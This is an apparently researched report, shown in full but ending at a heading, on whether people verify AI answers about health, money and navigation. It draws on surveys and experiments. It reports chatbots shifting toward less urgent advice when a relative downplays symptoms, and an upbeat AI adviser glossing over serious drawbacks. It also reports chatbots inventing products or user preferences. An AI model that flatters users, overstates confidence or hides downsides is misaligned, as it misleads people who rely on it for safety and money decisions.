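Someone with a worrying symptom has more reason to check an AI answer than someone paid ten cents per trivia question, and often has a professional to check it with. KFF surveyed 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026, and 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Of those who asked about physical health, 58% followed up with a professional, which is the rate used in the health illustration. Of those who asked about mental health, 42% followed up with a mental health professional, though this figure is based on only 234 people and has a margin of error of 8 percentage points.

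### Does a later visit count as a check?

Patients may see a doctor because they believed the chatbot, rather than to check its answer. For example, a chatbot might tell a man with a worsening asthma attack to see a doctor within two days when he should go to an emergency department at once. If he follows that advice, he counts among the 58% who followed up, even though the answer misled him and the doctor may correct it too late.

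Some patients ask a chatbot about their health after seeing a doctor, and they may be using it to check the doctor. In a survey that Gallup and West Health conducted in late 2025, 59% of people who had used AI for health advice in the past 30 days had used it for research before seeing a doctor, and 56% had used it afterwards (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*).

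KFF's question also leaves out some checks, such as reading a hospital's website. Many of the health questions people ask AI hardly need a doctor. In the Gallup survey, 59% of recent users had asked about nutrition or exercise.

Asking people how often they verify what they read would probably give a figure lower than 58%. In May 2026, KFF asked people who get health information from social media how often they follow up with a doctor to verify it, and only 36% said every time or most of the time. KFF's summary suggests that few users of social media or AI verify what they read, but its figures on this come only from the social media users.

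Young users follow up with a provider much less often than the 58% average. In the earlier KFF poll, 36% of adults under 30 had asked AI about their physical health, and 21% of all adults under 30 had asked and not followed up, which is nearly six in ten of those who asked. Difficulty getting care is probably part of the reason. Among AI health users under 30, 38% said that not having a regular provider or not being able to get an appointment was a major reason for using AI, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over.

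Confidence may be another reason. In the May poll, 69% of people who use AI for health at least monthly were confident they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot, compared with 51% of people who use it occasionally or never. The poll didn't test whether they could.

### When the answer replaces a visit

Some people don't check with a doctor because they can't afford one. KFF found that 19% of people who use AI for health information said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, rising to 32% among those with household incomes below $40,000. Without the chatbot, many of them might have had no medical advice at all.

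The net number of people misled depends partly on what they would have done without the chatbot. If a woman with chest pain can't afford a doctor and would have stayed home anyway, a chatbot that wrongly tells her to stay home gives her a false belief but may not change what she does. Correct advice to go to hospital may save her life. Wrong reassurance does more damage to a patient who would otherwise have seen a doctor, because it removes the doctor's check.

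AP (2026) interviewed Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Texas who seems able to call her doctor. When she has a question about symptoms from her weight-loss injections, she asks ChatGPT instead.

Gallup asked people whether they had skipped seeing a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of information from AI (West Health-Gallup, *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). Raynes and Maese report that 14% of recent users said yes, which they project to about 14 million American adults.

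That projection is hard to reconcile with the survey's other figures. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) puts the number of AI health users at just over 66 million, and 14% of that is only about 9 million. To get 14 million, the 14% would have to apply to 100 million people. Gallup may have asked the question of a broader group than the quarter of adults it counts as AI health users, since 2,407 of the 5,660 people in the survey (43%) answered it. Until Gallup explains the difference, a range of 9 to 14 million seems safer.

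Most of those visits may have been unnecessary. But if even one in a hundred was a visit the patient needed, 90,000 to 140,000 people went without necessary care within 30 days because of what AI told them. (The one in a hundred is an assumption, since the survey didn't ask what became of these people.)

People don't seem to need much trust in AI to skip a visit. Only 4% of recent users said they strongly trust the accuracy of its health information. If that 4% and the 14% who skipped a visit come from the same group, at least seven in ten of those who skipped one lacked strong trust. In addition, 11% of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. That figure leaves out unsafe advice that people didn't recognize, and it may include safe advice that they misjudged.

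### What people do with a chatbot's suggestions

Surveys rarely establish whether the AI's advice was right. The experiment that produced the two different answers about a headache, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, did so by using invented patients. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten scenarios each. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a patient in each scenario might reasonably suspect.

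Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
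|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | About 47% | About the same as people using the models |

(The 47% is an estimate. Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, and the table assumes that a third of the chatbot users' answers named one.)

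People using the chatbots therefore made measurably no more or fewer mistakes about what to do than people using their usual sources, but they were worse at naming what might be wrong. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

On average, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, roughly 26 percentage points below the share of cases in which the models could identify one. The share of participants who named a relevant condition in their final answer was at least another 34 points lower. So about half of the people who had a relevant condition on their screen, or possibly more, left it out of their answer.

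Incomplete descriptions explain part of the early loss. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the participant's first message left out necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which gave the chatbot little opportunity to suggest other causes.

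The later loss is closer to a failure of checking. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were on the list. Choosing at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have given 34%, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good ones. (The other 66% shouldn't be read as an error rate for whole answers, since a chatbot that offers several possible explanations will normally include some that don't apply.)

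A few participants explained how they had decided. One was reassured that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another appears to have withheld some symptoms on purpose, then used them to test the conditions the chatbot suggested. This is a cleverer test than rereading the answer, but it still depends on the same chatbot.

### Would newer models do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models know more medicine, but that leaves little to gain in identifying conditions, because GPT-4o already named a relevant one in 94.7% of cases when it had the full scenario. To help more with that task, a newer model would mainly have to ask better questions and make its main advice harder to miss. There was more room for improvement in choosing a course of action, which GPT-4o alone got right in only 64.7% of cases.

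Incomplete information is still a problem. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models advise patients on where to seek care, reports 66.9% accuracy when the model had enough information and 33.5% when it didn't. The two sets of cases may also differ in other ways, so missing information may not explain the whole gap.

Testing new models with an AI playing the patient seems to give a misleading picture, though it would be cheaper than testing with people. When Bean and colleagues tried it, the simulated patients chose the right course of action 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, well above the rates for human participants. The simulated results also did little to predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. A simulated patient is probably better than a real one at describing symptoms and picking out the important part of a reply.

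### Emergencies that a chatbot plays down

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, without human users. The test used 60 patient descriptions written by clinicians. Each had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care such as a lack of insurance, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. The widely reported figure of 52% for missed emergencies comes from this study.

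That 52% is 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 were about either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The researchers tested four textbook emergencies separately.

| Emergency | Responses | Advised waiting 24–48 hours to see a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 (16%) |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

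Across all 192 responses, the share of missed emergencies is 17%. Neither figure measures how often AI misses emergencies in real use, but the asthma result is still alarming because asthma attacks are common.

In one asthma case, the AI wrongly advised against going to the emergency department, even though the same answer described the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of not breathing well enough. A doctor would probably notice the contradiction, but a patient would need to know that raised carbon dioxide in someone who is wheezing can mean that the lungs are starting to fail.

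Asking family first may not provide an independent check either. When two levels of urgency were both reasonable, the chatbot changed its recommendation in 13% of responses with a reassuring comment from a friend or relative, compared with 3% without one. Nearly all the changed recommendations were still medically acceptable, and only about half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care. But if a patient types that her husband thinks her symptoms are nothing serious and the chatbot agrees, its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

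ChatGPT Health's warnings were also inconsistent. In one case of a patient with suicidal thoughts, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 versions that described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 that added normal test results. The absence of a banner therefore doesn't mean the situation is safe.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". She had a point about the format, because the researchers told the chatbot to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message, and ask no clarifying questions, whereas an ordinary user can go back and forth with it.

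Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. They didn't have access to ChatGPT Health, so they gave the same patient descriptions to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These are the results for the four descriptions behind the 52% figure:

| Format | Emergencies rated as less urgent |
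|---|---|
| Original instructions, answer in one letter | 17% |
| Message in a patient's own style, answer in one letter | 21% |
| Message in a patient's own style, free answer | 50% |

The 17% can't be compared directly with the 52%, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only the basic version of each description. On those four versions, ChatGPT Health had missed one emergency (25%).

The free answers did much worse than those in the artificial format, though they should have done better if the format had caused the failures. However, every free answer that counted as a failure had recommended seeing a doctor the same day. The scale had no category between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now", so the graders placed same-day advice in the less urgent one. Also, 60% of the free answers made the need for more urgent care depend on something the patient was supposed to check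 or report. The test used only a single message, so we can't tell what would have happened next.

In another part of the study, the researchers used their own asthma case and got the opposite result. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. So OpenAI is right that the format can change the result enormously, but this evidence doesn't show that ordinary conversations are safer. Conditional advice such as "Go to hospital if your breathing gets worse" also protects only patients who can recognize that their breathing has got worse, which is difficult.

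About 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. Mount Sinai's press release for the study, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), gives that figure as the number of daily ChatGPT Health users. But only a small group of early users had access to ChatGPT Health at the time, according to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*. Multiplying 40 million by 52% would therefore count people who weren't using ChatGPT Health and treat every health question as an emergency.

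More recent models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Because the sample was only 50 responses, the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

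A patient can't rely on the chatbot's stated confidence to spot these mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 cases in which a chatbot treated a psychiatric emergency as less urgent, and the stated confidence was high in every one. The ratings were too uniform to be of much use, because the chatbots gave high confidence to 95.6% of all their answers. At that rate, there would be about a one in three chance that all 23 would be high even if confidence had nothing to do with accuracy, so the result doesn't show that the chatbots were especially sure of their worst mistakes.

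### How well doctors resist wrong advice

Experiments in which doctors themselves receive wrong advice from a machine suggest that it was too optimistic to assume, in the health illustration, that doctors catch every error a patient brings to them.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists were given suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

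| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares results after right and wrong suggestions, so part of each gap comes from the right suggestions helping. It doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone.

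*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared doctors' answers to medical questions before and after they saw a language model's answer. Doctors who had been right on their own resisted the model's wrong answers 64.6% of the time, and those who had been wrong adopted its right answers 64.3% of the time. Doctors therefore gave way to good advice nearly twice as often as to bad advice (64% against 35%), which means they could tell the two apart to some extent. The sample was small, so the true figure for resisting bad advice could be anywhere from 51% to 78%.

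The model's answers came with sources, and the doctors judged whether each source supported the answer. They resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when they thought no source supported it, but only 35% of the time when they thought at least one did. Sources also raised the adoption of correct advice from 34% to 77%. A wrong answer with a convincing source is therefore particularly dangerous, because the doctor has some reason to think the answer has passed a check. But doctors who already find an answer persuasive may also judge its sources more generously.

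In the health illustration, if users took 58% of the 400,000 daily wrong answers to a doctor, and doctors caught 64.6% of those, about 250,000 errors would remain. At the same 80% acceptance rate, about 200,000 users would be misled each day instead of 134,000. This estimate is rough. A doctor who examines a patient before hearing the chatbot's answer may be harder to mislead than one who sees the answer during a test. But the 64.6% includes only doctors who knew the right answer to begin with.

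### When the doctor would have been wrong anyway

In most of these experiments the AI is wrong unusually often. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial with a much lower error rate. Pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, examined lung tissue with and without help from an image-reading AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, or 2.3%.

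In 93 of those 120 cases (78%), the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one. People accepted a similar share of wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment. But in 81 of the 93 cases, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist switched from a right diagnosis to the AI's wrong one. Over the whole trial, pathologists corrected 477 wrong diagnoses and changed 32 right ones to wrong ones, including those 12.

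The AI's own developers ran this trial, but it is still important to distinguish all the wrong diagnoses that matched the AI's from the cases where doctors abandoned a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. The first number was almost eight times the second, though the 12 cases in the second group are not negligible. Pathologists had been right without the AI in at most 39 of the 120 cases, so they gave up at least three in ten of their right diagnoses for the AI's wrong ones. That is similar to the 35% in the study of doctors using a language model, even though this AI was far more reliable than the ones in most experiments.

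Explaining the AI's reasoning doesn't seem to help much. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar result for rare blood diseases. After a misleading answer, doctors' second diagnoses were often no better than their first, or even worse, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't solve the problem. The doctors tended to rate the misleading answers poorly, so some may have noticed that something was wrong but couldn't work out the right diagnosis. However, the estimates are extremely imprecise.

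Doctors also ignore good advice from AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors gained almost nothing from using the model, much like the members of the public in Bean and colleagues' experiment. They may be getting better at using AI advice. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but doctors with AI still did no better than the AI alone.

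### Why checking is harder for a patient

A doctor's main advantage is that she often knows the right answer before the AI gives one. Most participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment chose the wrong course of action even when they could use any source they liked, so they usually had no correct view of their own to defend. Doctors outside their specialty are in a similar position. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI advice more often, and that people defer to AI more when its answer is harder to check. Most medical answers are hard for a patient at home to check, while a doctor can listen to the lungs or order a blood test.

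Patients sometimes have more time than doctors to check an AI answer. Someone wondering about a new medicine can spend an evening reading about it, which few doctors could do for one patient. In the trial with 50 doctors, those who had the language model spent 519 seconds on each case and those without it spent 565, so having an AI answer to consider didn't lead them to take longer. But a patient having an asthma attack doesn't have time to read, and help may not be available. In the Gallup survey, 42% of people who had recently used AI for health said they used it because they wanted help outside normal business hours.

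Doctors also have to answer for their decisions to patients, employers and sometimes courts, which may make them more careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to depend on accountability, the task and the design of the system. Patients have the most to lose from a wrong answer, but nobody will ask them to justify believing it, and no colleague will review their decision.

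Adam Rodman, a Harvard hospital doctor who researches AI, told Riddle that a good time to use a chatbot is just before or after seeing a doctor. He discouraged using one to decide whether something is an emergency. Patients who follow this advice give a doctor a chance to catch the chatbot's mistakes, but that check is weaker if the doctor has asked the same model.

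## Do people check financial answers from AI?

Patients who doubt a chatbot's answer can often ask a doctor, but people with money questions are less likely to have a professional to ask. In a Gallup survey that Kemp describes in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, 75% of American adults had sought financial guidance in the past year. Of those, 73% had done their own research online, 32% had used a professional adviser, and 18% had used AI tools such as ChatGPT.

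### How many people ask AI about money

The 18% leaves out people who sought no guidance, so about one in seven of all American adults had asked AI. Probably more had read AI answers about money, since many who did their own research will have seen the AI summaries above their search results. Gallup ran the survey with Edward Jones, a firm that sells financial advice, but the method was sound. *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026) reports that Gallup questioned 5,075 adults in March and April 2026, using a panel designed to represent the population.

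*The Early Adopters*, by Walster and Waters, gives a lower figure: 7% of Americans said in 2025 that they had used a chatbot for financial advice, up from 3% in 2024. Some of the difference may be growth since 2025, and some probably comes from how the questions were worded.

The consumer group Which? surveyed 4,189 UK adults in September 2025 and found that 17% always or often relied on AI for financial advice. It is unclear whether this means 17% of all adults or 17% of the half who search the web with AI, which would be about 9% of all adults.

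Use is much higher among young people interested in investing. *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports that four in five less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. The FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 on a single day in July 2026, all of whom owned investments or would consider buying some within a year.

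Surveys by banks and other companies are weaker evidence, because the companies often have something to promote and news reports rarely give the exact question. Lloyds Bank found that 53% of British adults use AI to help with savings, according to Jenkin's *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?* The lender Zable found that only one in ten use it for financial planning, according to IFA Magazine's *Over 3 million Brits turn to AI for financial planning advice*. The two figures may not contradict each other, because "help with savings" could include something as simple as asking what an interest rate is.

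### What they say about checking, and what they do

In the FCA's survey, 86% of respondents understood the need to check the sources an AI refers to, but 38% believed it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on the AI's output. At least 24% therefore held both views. The two are compatible, since people can know that they should check and still think it acceptable not to. Some may also have thought that somebody else was checking, because 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated.

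None of these figures shows how many people checked an answer before acting on it, but the Gallup survey shows that many young users didn't ask a professional. About a quarter of Gen Z adults who sought guidance had used AI, and only 14% had used an adviser. Even if everyone in that 14% had also used AI, 11 of every 25 AI users (44%) would have had no adviser that year. If the two choices were unrelated, the share would be 86%. Users without an adviser may have checked in other ways, such as by asking a parent or reading a government website.

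Only 20% of the roughly 1,000 American adults surveyed for AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

There is very little evidence on whether people check financial answers from AI. Moneysmart, the Australian regulator's consumer website, had about 9.1 million visitors in the year to mid-2026, down from more than 11 million, according to Professional Planner's *How AI use is reshaping financial advice consumption* (2026). The regulator attributes the fall partly to AI platforms and AI search summaries. The fall is a little worrying because people could use Moneysmart to check a chatbot's answers. But most of the lost visitors may be people who used to start there and now start with a chatbot, and the count doesn't show whether they check its answers elsewhere.

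Yazan and colleagues collected browser records that directly show whether people checked answers, but none of their six questions involved a financial decision. The closest was which investment firm had recently committed a $5 billion fund to India. A comparable study of people choosing a pension or filling in a tax return would fill the largest gap in this evidence.

### Tests of the answers

Which? tested six AI tools in September 2025 with 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. One question contained a deliberate mistake: "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" An ISA is a British account that shelters savings and investments from tax, and people can pay in at most £20,000 a year. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice on investing the full £25,000, which could lead someone to break the tax rules.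 Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it.

Someone who asked for the ISA limit would probably have got a better answer. But a person who already believes the limit is £25,000 has no reason to ask, and an answer that doesn't correct the figure makes them more confident in it.

Another question was how to claim a tax refund. ChatGPT and Perplexity mentioned the free government service but also linked to companies that charge high fees for the same thing. A user who followed those links could end up worse off than one who didn't.

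The tools' overall scores ranged from 55% to 71%. Subtracting these scores from 100% doesn't give error rates, because the scores combine accuracy with qualities such as clarity and usefulness.

Jenkin, who writes about savings for Which?, asked the free version of ChatGPT about savings accounts on March 10, 2026. Its answer gave £85,000 as the most that the government-backed compensation scheme would protect if a bank failed. The limit had risen to £120,000 more than three months earlier. When he asked again how much of his savings was protected, he got the same figure. ChatGPT corrected the figure only after he told it to reveal its source.

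So asking for a source worked here, but Jenkin asked because he already knew the right figure. A user quoted in a news report in the AI Incident Database also already knew the right figures, and noticed that ChatGPT had used the wrong tax credits and rates. The user worried that people who knew less would have relied on them.

OpenAI told Jenkin that ChatGPT doesn't know about events after its training unless it uses tools, and recommended turning on web search.

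This error was fairly harmless. A saver with £100,000 in one bank might move £15,000 to another for no reason, spending an hour on paperwork and perhaps losing a little interest. If the limit had fallen from £120,000 to £85,000 and the chatbot had still given the old figure, the same saver would have had £15,000 unprotected without knowing it.

### One wrong threshold in many households

In *Can AI replace financial advice?*, Rowe interviews Josh Wilson, a data journalist who asked five chatbots 15 common money questions for Which? The chatbots did well on simple questions, such as how much the state pension is worth, but they also recommended savings products that didn't exist.

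Wilson asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions and deliberately didn't mention that he was in the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini both told him that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, which is an American rule. British insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years.

Suppose 100,000 British travelers ask this question, and all of them had treatment for a heart problem about a year ago. The chatbot gives everyone the American rule, and 80% accept it, as in the health illustration. That means 80,000 people buy insurance without declaring the problem. If one in 200 of them then needs hospital treatment for it abroad, at an average cost of £10,000, and the insurers refuse to pay, 400 households face bills totaling £4 million. (All of these numbers are assumptions, and the real total would be lower, because an insurer's form usually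 states the period it wants to know about and some people will read it carefully.)

The other 79,600 come home without a problem. They had no valid cover for their heart condition but didn't find out, so they will probably trust the chatbot a little more next year.

### Facts can be looked up, but advice often can't

Users who think to look can check the ISA allowance, the deposit limit and the period an insurer asks about on an official website or in the insurer's own documents. This takes a few minutes.

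Omissions are harder to catch. ChatGPT suggested that Jenkin put £5,000 in a Chase account paying 4.5%. The rate was correct, so looking it up would have confirmed the answer. But the rate included a temporary bonus, and ChatGPT didn't mention that it would later fall to 2.25%. A saver who relied on the answer would then earn £112.50 a year less than expected.

Advice about what to do with the money is even harder to check, because the right choice depends on the person's plans, their debts and how they would cope with a loss. No official website can confirm that a particular person should put £25,000 in shares. A human adviser can give a second opinion, but can also be wrong.

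People also can't tell much about the advice from how the investment turns out. Suppose a chatbot recommends a fund that returns on average one percentage point a year less than a sensible alternative, and the yearly difference between them has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the differences are normally distributed and independent from year to year, the worse fund still has a 46% chance of beating the alternative in the first year and a 38% chance over ten years.

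A common rule is to treat a difference as real when it is at least twice its standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of years. For the average difference here to reach that level takes

(2 × 10 / 1)² = 400 years

The bad advice is still expensive. Over 20 years, £25,000 grows to about £66,300 at 5% a year but only £54,800 at 4%. If the gap comes from higher fees, the investor can find them in the fund's documents before buying. But if it comes from a poor choice of companies, the investor can't tell whether the advice was good just from making or losing money.

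In the laboratory, people learned to distrust an unreliable AI adviser because they got clear feedback. Investors rarely get such feedback, and a person may choose a pension only once or twice.

### Experiments on bad financial advice

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could tell a better AI adviser from a worse one. Each participant played an investor who had particular preferences, such as steady income from well-established companies. An AI adviser asked about those preferences and then discussed four stocks, one at a time. Afterwards the participant ranked the stocks, and the researchers scored how closely this ranking matched a financial expert's. A score of 1 means the rankings were identical, 0 means they were unrelated, and −1 means one was the reverse of the other.

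| AI adviser | Agreement with the expert | Willingness to use the adviser (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Not told the investor's preferences | 0.11 | 5.3 |
| Told the preferences | 0.31 | 5.5 |
| Told the preferences, conscientious personality | 0.26 | 4.9 |
| Told the preferences, extroverted personality | 0.12 | 5.5 |

One group of participants tried the first two advisers, and another group tried the last two. The extroverted adviser gave worse guidance than the conscientious one, yet people were more willing to use it. The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to skip over serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one expressed more uncertainty and gave a more balanced view. Some participants described the conscientious adviser as analytical but less confident. Here, too, people seem to have judged the adviser less favorably for being honest about its uncertainty.

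Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that people trusted the extroverted adviser more, but the evidence is thin. Emotional trust was significantly higher only among participants whose preferences both advisers had understood, and the published averages suggest there were just 17 of them. Trust in the adviser's competence was about the same for both. The researchers also don't report that the gap in guidance, 0.26 against 0.12, was statistically significant.

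In the same study, the adviser sometimes got most of an investor's preferences wrong, either because the participant had confused terms such as "growth stock" and "value stock" or because the model had invented a preference. In those cases, participants' rankings tended to run opposite to the expert's, with an average score of −0.23, compared with 0.48 when the adviser understood the preferences.

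Participants don't seem to have noticed when the adviser misunderstood them in this way. The published averages imply that this happened to about eight people, and that they still rated "The advisor understands my needs" at about 5.3 out of 7 on average. The others gave it 5.9. Eight people are too few for a reliable average.

All these results come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, and a newer one would probably misunderstand investors less often. The participants were investing for an invented person and earned £10 an hour regardless of how well they chose.

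In the experiment in *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024), participants did have a financial incentive. They relied too much on advice simply because they knew an AI had generated it, and followed it even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment. This often led to worse outcomes for them and also affected third parties, as can happen when a parent follows a chatbot's advice on a child's savings. But the task wasn't specifically about finance, and neither experiment put people's own savings at risk, so we don't know how much more careful people would be with £25,000 of their own.

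### When the alternative is no advice

A full review by a British financial adviser costs roughly £1,000, according to NotLtd's *Half of UK adults now use AI for financial advice, study finds*. Someone with £200,000 to invest may find that worth paying, but it would use up a fifth of £5,000 in savings. In the Gallup survey, 60% of the people classed as financially fulfilled had used an adviser, compared with 14% of those classed as financially stressed. The stressed group was somewhat more likely to have used AI (21% compared with 15%).

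A chatbot that gets the basics right could be valuable to people who can't afford an adviser. Suppose a woman has £2,000 in a savings account paying 4% and owes £2,000 on a credit card charging 25%. If she follows a chatbot's advice to pay off the card with her savings, she will be about £420 better off after a year, though she will have less cash for an emergency. That gain is more than three times what a saver would lose in a year because of the missing detail about the Chase account. Taha Choukhmane, an economist at MIT, recommended to Morga that people use AI to explain things such as the difference between a mutual fund and an index fund.

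However, most people who ask AI about money could ask someone else too. Among financially stressed Americans who sought guidance, 43% had asked family. These surveys and tests don't measure how often relatives and ordinary websites are wrong about money, so we can't work out the net number of people AI misleads.

The people who most want AI advice may not be well placed to check it either. In *Retirement Savers and AI Advice*, Hector Ortiz analyzed a 2024 survey of Americans and found that retirement savers were more interested in AI advice if they had heavy debts, had experienced fraud, or couldn't answer basic questions about inflation and compound interest. Ortiz argues that AI could reach people who now get no advice, but that these people may be less able to absorb a loss. Someone with £25,000 in savings can easily absorb a £200 loss, but someone with no savings might miss a rent payment.

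## Do people check directions and travel advice from machines?

Pilots, ship's officers and drivers have all followed machines that were wrong while the correct information was in front of them. Navigation errors ought to be fairly easy to catch, since a driver can often see through the windshield that a direction is wrong, while an investor who takes bad advice may never find out.

Satellite navigation in a car or phone finds the vehicle's position from radio signals and computes a route from map data. Automation on an aircraft or ship monitors instruments, warns the crew and often steers, while trained people supervise it. A chatbot that plans a trip writes text about places, possibly without looking anything up first.

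### Missing what the computer doesn't announce

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and two colleagues tested whether people monitor their instruments less closely when a computer monitors them too. In their experiment, published in 1999, 80 students flew a basic flight simulator, and half of them had a computerized aid that announced events and gave instructions. Aviation Today (2000) reported that students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, although their instruments contradicted them.

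According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, the students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Of 100 such events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six. The researchers had told the students that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't.

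| Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | No instruction to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

There is no matching figure for wrong instructions in the group without the aid, but that group's totals suggest the students made almost no mistakes on these six events.

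The aid still helped on balance. Students who had it gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events and lost about six on the other 12. If they had treated it the same way regardless of how often it failed, it would have done more harm than good only above a failure rate of about 20%. The corresponding threshold for the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment was about 64%. The aid's threshold is lower because students without it already handled 84% of events correctly.

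Afterwards, the students estimated on average that the aid had announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions had been right. The true figure was 94% for both. They had followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions, even though they thought the aid was wrong nearly one time in five and knew that the gauges on the same screen were accurate. All but one student followed at least one wrong instruction, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

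These were students earning course credit, and pressing the wrong button had no consequences. But professional pilots made a similar mistake in a more realistic simulator. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that a real fire would also show on five other indicators. Nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running. They would probably have said in a survey that they check such warnings.

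A second person in the cockpit doesn't seem to help much. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. The crews were again students, and the researchers had also given the second person 75 multiplication problems to do, so a less busy partner might have caught more.

### Thirty-three hours off course

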